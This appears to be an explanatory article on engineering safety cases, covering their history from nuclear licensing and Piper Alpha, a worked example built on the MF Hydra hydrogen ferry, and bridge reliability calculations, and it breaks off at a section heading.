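# Safety cases for new and complex technologies, from bridges to software and AI

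## What is a safety case, and why do new technologies need one?

A safety case is a document or set of documents that uses reasoning and evidence to show why a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system normally writes it, and a regulator or another independent reviewer decides whether it is convincing. British nuclear licensing introduced the idea in 1965. It later spread to oil platforms, railways, military equipment and tall residential buildings, and some developers of artificial intelligence now use the term.

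Almost anything can be the "system" in a safety case. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, included a network of pipes, a software configuration and a set of operating procedures. The standard is "safe enough" because absolute safety is unattainable, so the writer has to compare the system with some notion of tolerable risk. The setting matters just as much. Kelly used the example of arguing that an ordinary house brick is safe. A brick is almost harmless in a garden wall, but it could kill someone if it were on the edge of a scaffold above a pavement.

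### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose a father has hung a swing from an oak in the garden and has to convince a doubtful grandmother that it is safe before anyone uses it. He begins by claiming that the swing is no more dangerous than the ones in the park for one child of up to 40 kilograms, in calm weather, until the end of the summer. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, and this one is his top-level claim, which the whole safety case has to support. It specifies the system, its use, its setting and the level of safety.

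The argument is the reasoning that connects this claim to the facts. He says a child could be hurt if the rope snapped, the branch broke, the swing carried her into the trunk or she fell off. He then makes a smaller claim about each danger: the rope is strong enough, the branch is sound, the trunk is out of reach, and a child who fell would land on something soft. The evidence is whatever supports those smaller claims. The label on the rope gives a breaking load of 400 kilograms. Two adults sat on the swing together for ten minutes and the branch held. A tape measure shows a good gap between the trunk and the top of the arc, and there are 20 centimetres of bark chips under the seat.

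The grandmother may doubt the evidence, because the label describes new, dry rope. Or she may accept all the evidence and still reject the argument, because its list of ways someone could get hurt leaves out a knot failing.

*The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) describes draft British rules for air traffic control software that separate direct evidence, which bears on the claim itself, from backing evidence, which gives grounds for trusting the direct evidence. Testing the swing with two adults provides direct evidence. If the father also checked that the bathroom scales he weighed them on were accurate, that check is backing evidence.

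Real safety cases often leave out the argument. Kelly reviewed a number of them and often found hundreds of pages of analysis with little explanation of how it related to the safety objectives, so readers had to guess at the reasoning. He warned that a company can have a document called the Safety Case without having a safety case. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how the Royal Air Force had such a document for its Nimrod aircraft, one of which caught fire in the air in 2006, killing all 14 people on board.

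The swing example also illustrates the terms used to describe danger. A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to harm. A rope worn half through is a hazard even when nobody is on the swing. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. A child is much more likely to graze a knee than break their neck, but a broken neck is so much worse that a sensible parent puts more effort into preventing it. Bark chips lower the risk by making a fall less serious, even though they don't make it less likely. Residual risk is what remains after all the safety measures are in place. The operating environment is the set of conditions in which the safety case is meant to hold, here one light child in calm summer weather. The father's argument doesn't apply to two teenagers on the swing in an October gale, because those conditions are outside the operating environment.

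A safety case differs from a certificate or a test report in what it concludes. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), it has to conclude that the system is safe enough. Showing that the design follows a standard or that the developer ran the best available tests can be evidence for that conclusion but can't replace it. The reviewer also starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade the reviewer otherwise.

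### Two ways to write a safety rule

Whether anyone needs such an argument depends on how the regulator writes the rules. Penny and colleagues use the example of a cliff. Prescriptive rules would require the landowner to install a rail one metre high along the edge, while goal-based rules would require only that people not fall off. Under goal-based rules, the landowner chooses how to prevent falls and must argue that the method works.

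*Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) showed that British factory law had long contained both detailed rules and general goals. The Power Press Regulations of 1965 forbade anyone to use a press after its tools were set until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. The Factories Act of 1961 set the more general goal of securely fencing every dangerous part of machinery, without specifying which parts were dangerous or what sort of fence to use. Its wording restated law from the early 1900s.

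Prescriptive rules have several advantages. They record lessons from earlier failures, an inspector can check them quickly, and a small firm can follow them without hiring a safety analyst. Many people credited the power press rules with a dramatic fall in accidents, though Wilkinson doubted that anyone had researched the cause in detail and thought the rules would have achieved less without active inspectors. Still, it is hard to improve on a specific instruction for a familiar machine that injures people in familiar ways.

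Complying with safety rules does not prevent accidents that no rule covers. Lord Robens, who chaired a government committee on workplace safety from 1970 to 1972, had figures for 270 accidents on 140 construction sites in 1966. Even in this long-established industry, only 19 per cent of the accidents could be put down to breaches of the law, according to Allison (1995), in *Nearing The "Sunny Uplands" of Robens' Self Regulation*. Penny and colleagues added that a firm that has carried out every listed action has done its legal duty, so if an accident follows, people blame the regulations and whoever wrote them. This gives the firm little reason to look for dangers itself.

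Both problems get worse with a new technology. There may be no code of practice, because a regulator who has never seen the machine cannot specify its guard rail. Or there may be a code for an older, similar technology, which the developer follows faithfully while missing a hazard that its writers never encountered. Penny and colleagues thought that prescriptive rules in innovative industries could be inappropriate at best and could create unnecessary dangers at worst. A one-metre rail does not protect a paraglider who launches from the cliff, and the paraglider may well trip on it. They also expected such rules to eventually stop firms from adopting current best practice, because the rules reflect practice at the time they were written. The goal of keeping people from falling off the cliff does not date in the same way, because it applies whatever they are doing there. The person who designed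 the new activity is also better placed than the regulator to work out how they might fall.

That argument, based on what rule-writers can know, is strong, but there is little empirical evidence for it. In *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, Rae and McDermid (2012) considered whether there was an empirical basis for favouring one kind of regulation over the other and reached no definitive conclusion. Goals are also harder to work with. Penny and colleagues reported that contractors under the British defence standards that used them often struggled to produce a reasonable argument, because safety expertise was scarce and safety staff arrived after the design was finished. Regulators also need more skill to judge an argument than to check items off a list.

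In practice the two approaches mix. The US National Academies classify safety regulations by whether they specify means or ends, and warn that people often call a rule "performance-based" when it requires a management process and leaves the details to the firm. A duty to write a safety case combines the two, because it sets a goal and also requires the operator to carry out a particular kind of analysis. Wilkinson pointed out that once the regulator has accepted a safety case, it becomes an offence to run the installation in any way other than the one the case describes. The operator has in effect written its own prescriptive rules for one installation, and has had to justify them.

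### From nuclear licences to Piper Alpha

The formal history of safety cases begins with nuclear power. In 1957 a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire. Nuclear Engineering International traces Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and its nuclear inspectorate to that accident. A later Act in 1965 required every nuclear plant to have a licence before it could operate, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case to that year. Standard licence condition 23 requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety (Office for Nuclear Regulation, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases*, 2022).

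Britain began requiring safety reports for some chemical sites after two disasters. In 1974 a modification to a process plant at Flixborough in England failed, and the explosion killed 28 people. Two years later a plant at Seveso in Italy released dioxin. From 1984 British manufacturers with large stocks of dangerous substances had to write a safety report on each site, though they did not need the regulator to accept it.

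None of this applied offshore. The rules for North Sea platforms had grown out of shipping law and the industry's own accidents. Allison, then head of the offshore division of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, explained that until the late 1980s the most serious accidents in British waters, apart from helicopter crashes, had come from structural failure. The authorities therefore concentrated on inspecting and certifying the installations, and on specific requirements for equipment and operations.

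On the night of 6 July 1988, staff on the Piper Alpha oil platform tried to restart a pump without knowing that someone had removed a safety valve. This probably caused a gas leak, according to a Commons debate in Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament. The gas exploded, a series of fires destroyed the platform, and 167 men died.

The government appointed a judge, Lord Cullen, to hold a public inquiry. When the energy secretary, John Wakeham, presented the report on 12 November 1990, he said the underlying causes were communication failures and weak management control (Hansard, 1990). Officials had inspected Piper Alpha regularly and found deficiencies, some of which led to prosecutions, but Cullen thought they had paid too little attention to how the operator, Occidental, managed safety.

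Piper Alpha shows how much rules can be shaped by the last kind of accident while the next one develops elsewhere, in this case in the handover between shifts and the paperwork for maintenance. The danger of oil and gas fires was already well known. Enforcement was also understaffed. Frank Dobson, replying for the opposition, said there were eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations. Prescriptive regulation might have done more with more staff.

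Cullen made 106 recommendations. The first was that regulations should require the operator to submit a safety case for each installation (quoted in Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). He wanted the other offshore rules mainly to set goals, but expected some detailed prescription to remain. The resulting regulations took effect on 31 May 1993. According to the Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), it would be unlawful to operate an installation without an accepted safety case after 30 November 1995.

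Acceptance was the main departure from the chemical rules. Barrell (1992) explained in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that onshore reports only had to give information, whereas an offshore operator had to demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate. It had to show that it had identified every hazard capable of causing a major accident and had reduced the risks to "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this British rule, known as ALARP, an operator can stop reducing a risk only if it shows that further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

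Wilkinson described how preparing a safety case revealed a fault on a platform from the 1970s, which its operator had modified to take an extra pipeline. Staff realised that long stretches of pressure-relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, and the company spent about £6 million fixing this. It is one case, from an author who favours the method, but the analysis did find the fault before it led to an accident.

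### Newer technology, thinner evidence

Many industries now use safety cases. Kelly listed projects that had used his notation for drawing safety arguments, including the Eurofighter's avionics, Rolls-Royce engine controls, an extension of the London Underground and Swedish air traffic control. Feakins and colleagues add healthcare and vehicles that rely on machine learning, and note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety policies. Norway, Australia and New Zealand require them for some systems, according to AmSECT, the American society for the specialists who run heart-lung machines. Britain extended the requirement to high-rise residential buildings in October 2023, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

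The owner of a tower block can draw on a long record of how such buildings burn, but the developer of a new technology has no such record. Penny and colleagues named three sources of evidence for a safety claim: field experience, testing and analysis. A new technology by definition has no field experience. Testing can replace only part of it, since they considered tests convincing only for claims of up to about 100,000 hours between failures, or about eleven years of continuous running, and the most critical systems must fail less often than that. Analysis needs an account of how the technology can fail, which engineers have usually built up by watching similar things fail. Backing evidence is also harder to find, because it often comes from equivalent technologies, and a truly new system has few.

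The regulator has reason to ask for more rigorous evidence when a technology is new. Penny and colleagues included novel solutions, complicated requirements and long chains of subcontractors among the factors that should call for greater rigour. They tried to turn these factors into a procedure for the published rules but could not find an acceptable one.

Nuclear regulators deal with the shortage of early evidence by letting the safety case develop in stages. At the concept stage, the Office for Nuclear Regulation accepts that the case will be mostly a statement of intent, claims and principles, and it expects the detailed evidence before the plant operates. This suits a power station, which takes years to go from design to loading its first fuel. A developer who releases a product to the public a few months after designing it may have to make the whole case at once, with no earlier model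 to learn from.

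## How is a safety case built when there is no track record?

In 2023 a Norwegian car ferry, MF Hydra, became the first ship to sail on liquid hydrogen. The technology chief of Norled, the ferry's operator, said that the only other user of liquid hydrogen as a fuel was the space industry (Norwegian Public Roads Administration, *MF Hydra sails on zero emission liquid hydrogen*, 2023). The Norwegian Maritime Authority had to decide whether the ferry could carry up to 299 passengers at a time, with no accident record to consult and no detailed rules for hydrogen-fuelled ships.

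The procedure comes from the *Guidelines for the Approval of Alternatives and Equivalents* (2013), published by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that sets the rules for shipping. The owner of an unusual ship has to demonstrate that the ship is as safe as one that follows the ordinary rules. The documents go by other names, but together they serve the same purpose as a safety case.

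### Describing the ferry

Building a safety case starts with a description of the system that is precise enough for other people to find fault with. *MF Hydra* (Østvik, 2021), a set of slides by Norled's project manager, describes a ferry with a vacuum-insulated tank that holds four tonnes of liquid hydrogen. A vaporiser turns the liquid into gas at 10 to 30°C and 3 to 5 bar. The gas then flows to two fuel cells in a separate room, which produce electricity. In an emergency, a mast vents hydrogen well above the deck. The ferry also has a battery and two diesel generators, according to MarineLink's *Norled's Hydrogen-powered Ferry Enters Service* (2023).

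The description has to define where the system ends, which can be difficult. Norled planned to bring hydrogen for its ferry from Germany by lorry every third week. A hose leak during refuelling would endanger people on both the ship and the quay, and Norled had to deal with a separate civil protection authority about the refuelling. If each authority's analysis covers only its own end of the hose, the hose itself is left out of both.

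The operating environment includes the triangular route between Hjelmeland, Skipavik and Nesvik, the salt air and vibration, the lorry deliveries, and a crew trained for hydrogen emergencies.

### Finding the hazards

IMO requires at least a hazard identification workshop, a structured brainstorming session about what could go wrong. MarHySafe's *Handbook for Hydrogen-Fuelled Vessels* (2021), from a joint project of companies and public authorities, lists hydrogen specialists, equipment suppliers, ship designers, the owner, the fuel supplier and the regulator among those who should attend. For an ordinary ferry, they could start from past accidents at sea, but for Hydra they had hydrogen accidents on land and their own knowledge, so the choice of participants matters more than usual. IMO tells the regulator to check the participants' qualifications before accepting the list of hazards.

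A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, makes the search for hazards less dependent on what people happen to think of. The team divides a detailed drawing into short sections and writes down what each section should do. It then combines a property, such as flow, pressure or temperature, with a guide word, such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" or "other than". For each combination, the team asks what could cause it, what would happen next and what already protects against it.

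For the pipe from Hydra's vaporiser to the fuel cells, "less temperature" could mean that the vaporiser's heating had failed and that hydrogen close to its boiling point of −253°C was entering a pipe meant for warm gas, which could turn brittle and crack. If the drawing shows nothing that would stop the flow, the team records an action, perhaps to fit a temperature sensor that closes a valve. "More pressure" could come from liquid trapped between two closed valves, which would boil as it warmed and would need a way out to the vent mast. "Other than" prompts the team to consider substances in the wrong place, such as hydrogen leaking from the vaporiser into the water pipes, a danger that MarHySafe mentions. The first two findings are invented, but a real HAZOP worksheet has hundreds of entries like these.

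HAZOP's guide words help a team find a hazard only if someone on the team knows enough to recognize it. A team that doesn't know cold can make a pipe brittle will consider "less temperature" and see no harm in it. HAZOP is also better at finding hazards from parts that deviate from their design than hazards from parts that all work as designed but are dangerous in combination. A newer method, system-theoretic hazard analysis, addresses these dangerous combinations.

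### Rating the risks

Once the team has listed the possible events, it has to rate the risk of each. Norled started by assessing how much harm the events could do. Østvik (2019), in *World's first ship driven by liquid hydrogen*, calculated that a break in a three-metre length of narrow liquid pipe would empty it in 7.5 seconds. If the hydrogen ignited, it would cause a small flash fire, dangerous to anyone nearby but unlikely to spread. A break in a gas pipe would release up to 54 grams a second and form a flammable plume 12 metres long.

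The fuel cell room was more worrying. If a leak went undetected for one minute with no ventilation, 83 grams of hydrogen would escape. An explosion of that much hydrogen would produce a peak pressure of 0.55 bar, and MarHySafe puts the strength of an ordinary, unreinforced ship's wall at about 0.5 bar.

To estimate how often such a wall would break, analysts can draw a fault tree. They put the unwanted event at the top and work backwards through its causes. If several causes must all occur, they join them with an AND gate and multiply the probabilities. If any one cause is enough, they use an OR gate and, for small probabilities, add the probabilities. Here the wall breaks if hydrogen leaks AND the shutdown fails AND the gas ignites. The shutdown fails if the gas detector doesn't respond OR the valve sticks.

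Suppose a serious leak happens once in 100 years, the detector and the valve each fail on one occasion in 100, and half of all undetected leaks ignite. These figures are invented. The wall would then break with a frequency of

0.01 × (0.01 + 0.01) × 0.5 = 0.0001 per year,

or once in 10,000 years. MarHySafe suggests that figure, from offshore oil practice, as a starting point for the most that a regulator might allow, with a stricter limit for large passenger ships.

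The tree also shows where extra equipment would help. With a second detector, the wall would break about half as often, because both detectors should fail together on only one occasion in 10,000. These figures hold only if the detectors fail independently. If both stop working when the same power supply fails, the second one adds very little. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several supposedly separate safeguards fail for one shared reason.

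For a new technology, the numbers at the bottom of the tree usually have the least evidence behind them. Østvik noted that data on frequencies were limited, and MarHySafe reported that analysts commonly use leak rates from natural gas systems because there is too little data for hydrogen. Hydrogen is harder to contain than natural gas, so it may leak more often. If it leaked ten times as often as the analyst assumed, the wall would break once in 1,000 years rather than once in 10,000, even if every other number in the tree were right.

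MarHySafe recommends considering leaks of every size and weighting each by its frequency. It argues that designing for the worst possible leak, which would require no frequencies, could easily rule out the whole ship, while designing for a milder leak chosen by judgement could leave it under-protected. The recommendation is reasonable, but it makes approval depend on the numbers with the least evidence. IMO therefore asks for an account of the uncertainties and of how sensitive the results are to them. An analysis that finds the ferry acceptable only at the most favourable leak rate gives little evidence that it is safe.

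### From risks to design measures

A safety requirement turns a risk into something that an engineer can build and test. MarHySafe gives a rule of thumb for the amount of hydrogen that can leak into a normally ventilated room without an explosion breaking the walls:

largest mass in kilograms = wall strength in bar × room volume in cubic metres ÷ 176.

A room of 77 cubic metres with ordinary walls could withstand the ignition of about 220 grams of hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks at 10 grams a second and the detector responds after ten seconds, 100 grams will have escaped. The hydrogen left in the pipe between the shutdown valves will escape too. If that is another 100 grams, the total is 200 grams and the walls should hold. The designer therefore has to ensure that a leak is detected within ten seconds and that the pipe holds no more than 100 grams between the valves. A detector that took 20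 seconds would let the total reach 300 grams.

MarHySafe advises designers to interrupt the chain of events as early as possible. They can put one pipe inside another to contain leaks, then use ventilation and detection to keep gas from building up, then remove sources of ignition, and only then rely on strong walls. IMO adds that design measures should normally take priority over procedures, so a valve that closes automatically is normally better than an instruction to the crew to close it.

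Many safety measures create new hazards. Adding shutdown valves reduces the amount of gas in each section of pipe, but each valve is another place where gas can leak. The ferry Hydra carries its tank on top, where leaking gas can disperse in the open air. But according to MarHySafe, a tank above deck makes leaks harder to detect, raises the ship's centre of gravity and exposes equipment to the weather.

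Calculation can help choose between safety measures. In a sample analysis by MarHySafe, the explosion pressure that a room would exceed once in 10,000 years was 0.8 bar. Better gas detection reduced it to 0.45 bar, and adding better ventilation reduced it to 0.05 bar. If the room has an ordinary wall that can withstand 0.5 bar, the original design fails, better detection alone barely passes, and both measures together pass with a large margin.

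### Writing down the argument

Norled aimed to show that Hydra was as safe as a diesel ferry, and Baird Maritime's *VESSEL REVIEW* reported that the authorities required a similar level of risk. As an invented example, the top-level claim might read, "On the Hjelmeland–Skipavik–Nesvik route, with a trained crew, Hydra is at least as safe for people on board and nearby as a new diesel ferry." Norled then doesn't have to argue about how much risk is acceptable in general, because the public already accepts diesel ferries. But it does have to compare a calculated risk with one based on decades of experience.

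The writer then breaks this claim into sub-claims, perhaps one for each major hazard, and continues until evidence can support each one directly. Two notations are common for drawing the result. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) came from the University of York in the early 1990s, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club now maintains it in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). The consultancy Adelard developed the other, which it describes in Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*. An invented branch about the fuel cell room would look like this in each:

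| Statement | GSN | CAE |
|---|---|---|
| An explosion in the fuel cell room will not break through to the rest of the ferry. | Goal | Claim |
| Argue that shutdown limits the gas, and that the walls withstand what is left. | Strategy | Argument |
| No more than 200 grams of hydrogen can leak into the room. | Goal | Claim |
| Timed tests of detectors and valves; calculation of pipe volume | Solution | Evidence |
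| The walls withstand an explosion of 200 grams of hydrogen. | Goal | Claim |
| Explosion simulation; structural calculation | Solution | Evidence |
| Final drawings of the fuel cell room | Context | Note on the claim |
| The ventilation is running. | Assumption | Note on the claim |

In a GSN diagram, goals are rectangles, strategies are parallelograms and solutions are circles. Solid arrowheads show what supports what, and hollow ones point to context and assumptions. No chain of arrows may lead back to its starting point, or a claim would support itself. CAE has fewer symbols, and its argument step is optional when the reasoning is obvious. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* similarly describes claim trees as a simplified version of GSN. GSN's separate symbol for assumptions is arguably useful for a new technology, because the argument depends on more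 assumptions and the symbol lets a reader find them quickly.

Writing out the branch makes it easier to challenge, though neither notation makes an argument true, as SCSC stresses about its own. The 200-gram limit is based on a leak of 10 grams a second. Norled's calculation for a broken gas pipe gave 54 grams a second, which would put 540 grams into the room in the ten seconds before the detector responded. If such a pipe runs through the fuel cell room, the sub-claim is false, and the designer needs a device that restricts the flow or a much faster detector. Reviewers call a specific reason for doubt like this a defeater.

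The owner can also use the assumptions to decide when to reopen the case. If the crew switches off the ventilation for repairs, the whole branch of the argument is unsupported until the fans are running again. In 2021 Norled hoped to replace German hydrogen with a Norwegian supply, possibly in 2025. If that change brought new lorries or hoses, the owner would have to revisit the refuelling analysis, even if the ferry itself had not changed. MarHySafe recommends a risk register that links each risk to the actions taken on it, so that the owner can trace what a change affects.

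### Deciding which parts are new

Most of a ferry's thousands of parts are not new, and technology qualification is a way of finding the ones that are and concentrating the work on them. Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Notes for Technology Qualification* defines it as providing evidence and arguments that a technology will function reliably in its operating environment, within specific limits, which is close to the definition of a safety case. The best-known procedure is DNV-RP-A203, from the Norwegian classification society DNV, which sets technical standards for ships and offshore equipment. Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, accepts the procedure as a way to meet its requirements for new technology.

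Engineers first specify what the technology has to do and under what conditions. They then split it into parts, rate how new each part is, work out how the new parts could fail, and plan tests or analysis for each possible failure. Finally, they compare the results with the original targets. DNV (2019) emphasises that a reader should be able to trace the path from targets through failure modes to evidence.

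The ratings run from 1 to 4. In IMO's version for ships, proven technology in a familiar use rates 1. Technology with only a limited history in the field adds one point, new or unproven technology adds two, and a new use adds one more. Hydra's diesel generators would rate 1, and its battery probably would too, since Norled had run a battery ferry since 2015. MarHySafe gives hydrogen tanks and fuel cells on ships a 4.

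That last rating is debatable. Fuel cells already power lorries and buses, so an owner could call them proven technology in a new use and rate them 2. MarHySafe argues that nobody has proved them in marine conditions. A 2 may need little more than a hazard workshop, whereas a 4 requires the owner to quantify every risk, because people without experience of a technology can't reliably say which of its hazards are minor. That extra work gives the owner a financial reason to prefer the lower rating, so the regulator should not leave the decision to the owner alone.

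Rating parts separately can also miss what is new about the whole. DNV's *Qualification of New Technology* (2012) warns that a novel assembly of proven components may count as new technology. On Hydra, the fuel cells have to work with the ship's power management, ventilation and alarms, and MarHySafe reports that these connections have proved critical. Qualification also doesn't replace the safety case, because a fuel cell could pass every reliability test and still be in a room where a small leak would blow out the wall.

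### Analysis, tests and prototypes

Analysis is usually the first evidence available, because engineers can do it before anyone builds anything. Computer models can compare thousands of layouts and simulate explosions that would be too dangerous to test on a ferry. But the models may get the physics wrong. MarHySafe reports that in experiments after the Piper Alpha disaster, explosion pressures reached almost ten times what the models had predicted. Hydrogen models have improved, and MarHySafe describes them as good for ordinary explosions. They are poor at simulating detonations, the most violent kind, and often lack validation for active safety measures such as water sprays.

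Component tests can check the assumptions behind the models. DNV certified Hydra's tank and fuel cells, and an engineer can measure how quickly a gas detector responds or find the pressure at which a wall panel breaks. Such tests are cheap to repeat and can go well beyond normal operating conditions. But a detector that responds in ten seconds on a bench may be slower in a room where fans blow the gas away from it.

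A prototype tests the parts together. Hydra went through a pilot test at the quay and then sea trials before its final approval, according to Riviera's *Norled's liquid hydrogen ferry Hydra to enter active service*. Trials like these are good at revealing frequent faults, such as a valve that freezes or an alarm that never reaches the bridge, but they reveal almost nothing about rare events. To be 95 per cent confident from operation alone that a wall would break less than once in 10,000 years, Norled would need about 30,000 years of sailing in which the wall never broke. For a risk this small, engineers can use a prototype only to check the numbers that go into the analysis.

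### When similarity misleads

Norled could also point to ferries that run on liquefied natural gas. Hydra's designer, LMG Marin, had used the same risk-based method to work on some of these between 2004 and 2006, and Østvik noted that those ships became the basis for later rules. An argument from similarity is that because one system was safe, a similar one will be too. It is attractive because it supplies a track record that the new system lacks, but it fails if the two systems differ in a property on which the first one's safety depended.

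Østvik listed a pressure-relief panel as a possible measure for Hydra's fuel cell room. In an explosion the panel gives way and lets the pressure out before the walls break. The good record of such panels in rooms containing natural gas does not show that they would protect this room, even though hydrogen is also a flammable gas, because that record depended on a slower flame. A hydrogen flame can travel about seven times as fast as one in methane, the main component of natural gas, and MarHySafe warns that the pressure can peak before a conventional panel has had time to open. Hydra would need a lighter panel that opens faster.

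Hydrogen also ignites more easily than methane. Methane burns only when it makes up between 5 and 17 per cent of the air, while hydrogen burns between 4 and 75 per cent. After a large leak, natural gas may be too concentrated to ignite at concentrations where hydrogen would still explode. Hydrogen can ignite from a spark with less than a tenth of the energy that methane needs.

A different setting can weaken the comparison even when the technology stays the same. The driver of a burning hydrogen lorry can get out and walk away, but passengers on a hydrogen ship in the middle of a fjord can't. A ship also has less room to keep people away from the fuel, and it exposes equipment to salt and constant movement.

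Hydrogen fires are about as severe as natural gas fires, so MarHySafe considers ordinary fire models good enough, provided that analysts enter the right properties for hydrogen. The owner has to make the comparison one property at a time, and the same applies to Hydra's successors. The company HAV designed a system with its liquid hydrogen tank below deck, and Hydra's record provides little evidence about a leak that can't disperse in the open air. Electric & Hybrid Marine Technology reported in *HAV Group hydrogen-based energy system receives preliminary approval* that the Norwegian Maritime Authority gave HAV's design its own preliminary assessment.

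### Introducing the technology in stages

Introducing a technology in stages builds up the missing track record while limiting how many people a mistake can hurt. Norled had approval in principle by March 2019 and had carried out a first quantified risk analysis by December 2021. Passengers came aboard only after the quayside test and sea trials.

Working in stages protects people only if someone can refuse to start the next stage. Under the IMO's procedure, the regulator may end the process if the design can't meet the agreed risk criteria even with extra safety measures. It should withhold preliminary approval until the owner has identified all the hazards and has at least a plan for controlling each one. Preliminary approval doesn't guarantee final approval. After the ship enters service, the regulator can require additional inspections and monitoring, then relax them as experience accumulates.

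An owner can add stop rules, which are conditions set in advance for halting operation, and can base some of them on the fault tree. If the tree uses a rate of one serious leak in 100 years, the chance of a leak in the first year is only about 1 per cent. A leak that year might be bad luck, but more likely the rate was too low, and a sensible rule would take the ferry off hydrogen until someone had found out. Hydra's diesel generators and battery make such a rule easier to keep, because the ferry can still run without hydrogen. The rule should cover small leaks and failed detectors as well as explosions, since a few years of service may produce several small leaks and detector failures but, with luck, no explosions.

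## How do structural engineers show that a bridge will stand?

Norled had no earlier hydrogen ferries to learn from, but an engineer designing an ordinary road bridge can draw on hundreds of similar bridges, laboratory tests of steel and concrete, and decades of wind and traffic records. The profession has condensed this experience into codes, which let engineers judge whether a bridge will stand by comparing its strength with the load on it. For most bridges, a calculation that follows the code provides much of the assurance that the safety case provided for the ferry.

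### From one safety factor to several

Suppose a post holds up one corner of a footbridge. Posts of this design fail at 600 kilonewtons (kN) on average, about the weight of 60 tonnes, and the heaviest load on the post in 50 years averages 300 kN. The factor of safety is the strength divided by this load, here 2. The safety margin is the strength minus this load, here 300 kN.

The engineer also has to decide what counts as failure. The Eurocodes, the European standards for designing structures, define failure using limit states. BSI's *EN 1990:2002* (2002), the head document of the series, defines these as states beyond which a structure no longer meets its design criteria. An ultimate limit state is collapse or something close to it. At a serviceability limit state, the structure stays up but no longer works properly, such as a footbridge that bounces so much that people avoid it. The engineer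 checks the two kinds separately because a post can be strong enough to prevent collapse and still allow too much movement.

A single factor of safety has to cover several doubts. The crowd may be heavier than expected, the material may be weaker, and the formula for the post's strength may be slightly wrong. The Eurocodes therefore use partial factors, which apply separately to loads and materials. The engineer starts from a cautious estimate of each quantity, known as its characteristic value. NSAI's *prEN 1990 Eurocode Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2020), a draft of the second generation of the code, gives typical definitions. The characteristic strength of a material is the value that 95 per cent of samples would exceed. For a changing load such as wind, the characteristic value is the one with a 2 per cent chance of being exceeded in any year.

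The engineer then multiplies each load by its partial factor and divides the strength by the factor for the material. Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, use the existing factors of 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.5 for variable ones. If the deck's own weight puts 120 kN on the post and the characteristic crowd load is 160 kN, the design load is

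1.35 × 120 + 1.5 × 160 = 402 kN.

The post passes if its characteristic strength, after division by the material's factor, is at least 402 kN. With the factors and strength data that Köhler and colleagues use, and ignoring buckling, posts of three common materials would need these strengths:

| Material | Standard deviation of strength, as a share of the average | Partial factor | Characteristic strength needed | Average strength needed |
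|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 5% | 1.0 | 402 kN | 484 kN |
| Concrete | 10% | 1.5 | 603 kN | 714 kN |
| Timber | 20% | 1.3 | 523 kN | 738 kN |

The average steel post has a factor of safety of about 1.7 against the unfactored load of 280 kN, and the average timber post about 2.6. Steel's partial factor of 1.0 adds no margin, but its characteristic strength is already set so low that only about one sample in 10,000 would fall below it. Concrete has a higher partial factor than timber even though its strength varies less. One likely reason is that engineers' formulas predict the strength of concrete in compression less accurately.

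### The reliability index

Partial factors allow for uncertainty without showing how likely the post is to fail. For that, engineers use the reliability index, written β. Let R be the post's strength, or resistance, and S the heaviest load it will meet in 50 years. Suppose that R and S are independent and that each follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The post fails if R − S is less than zero. The average of R − S is the average strength minus the average load, and its standard deviation (sd) comes from adding the two squared standard deviations and taking the square root. The index is the number of standard deviations between the average margin and zero:

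β = (mean R − mean S) ÷ √(sd R² + sd S²).

The probability of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value.

For the post with an average strength of 600 kN, suppose the standard deviation is 60 kN for strength and 52 kN for load. Then

β = (600 − 300) ÷ √(60² + 52²) = 300 ÷ 79.4 ≈ 3.8,

and the chance of failure in 50 years is about 8 in 100,000.

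Now suppose the builder switches to a supplier whose posts have the same average strength but vary twice as much, with a standard deviation of 120 kN. Then

β = 300 ÷ √(120² + 52²) = 300 ÷ 130.8 ≈ 2.3,

and the chance of failure is about 1 in 90. The factor of safety is 2 in both cases, yet the second post is nearly 140 times as likely to fail. To bring β back to 3.8, the builder would need posts with an average strength of about 800 kN, which is a factor of safety of almost 2.7. A margin means little unless the engineer also knows the uncertainty. With posts, the engineer can measure it by breaking a few dozen of them, an experiment that has no obvious counterpart in software.

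The result also depends on the shape of the curves. BSI notes that an extreme value distribution would suit variable loads better than a normal one. One example is the Gumbel distribution, which is often used for the worst storm in a period and makes very high values more likely. If the load on the first post followed a Gumbel distribution with the same average and standard deviation, the chance of failure would rise from about 8 in 100,000 to about 100 in 100,000. Nobody has observed one bridge for enough 50-year periods to tell from the record which curve is right at the extremes.

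The index also usually describes a single component rather than the whole bridge. *Reliability*, part of a model code by the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), explains that probabilistic design deals mainly with single components, although the failure of the whole system usually does the most harm. If a footbridge falls when any one of its four posts fails, it could be nearly four times as likely to collapse as a single post is to fail. If any three posts can hold it up, collapse could be much less likely.

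### Where the target comes from

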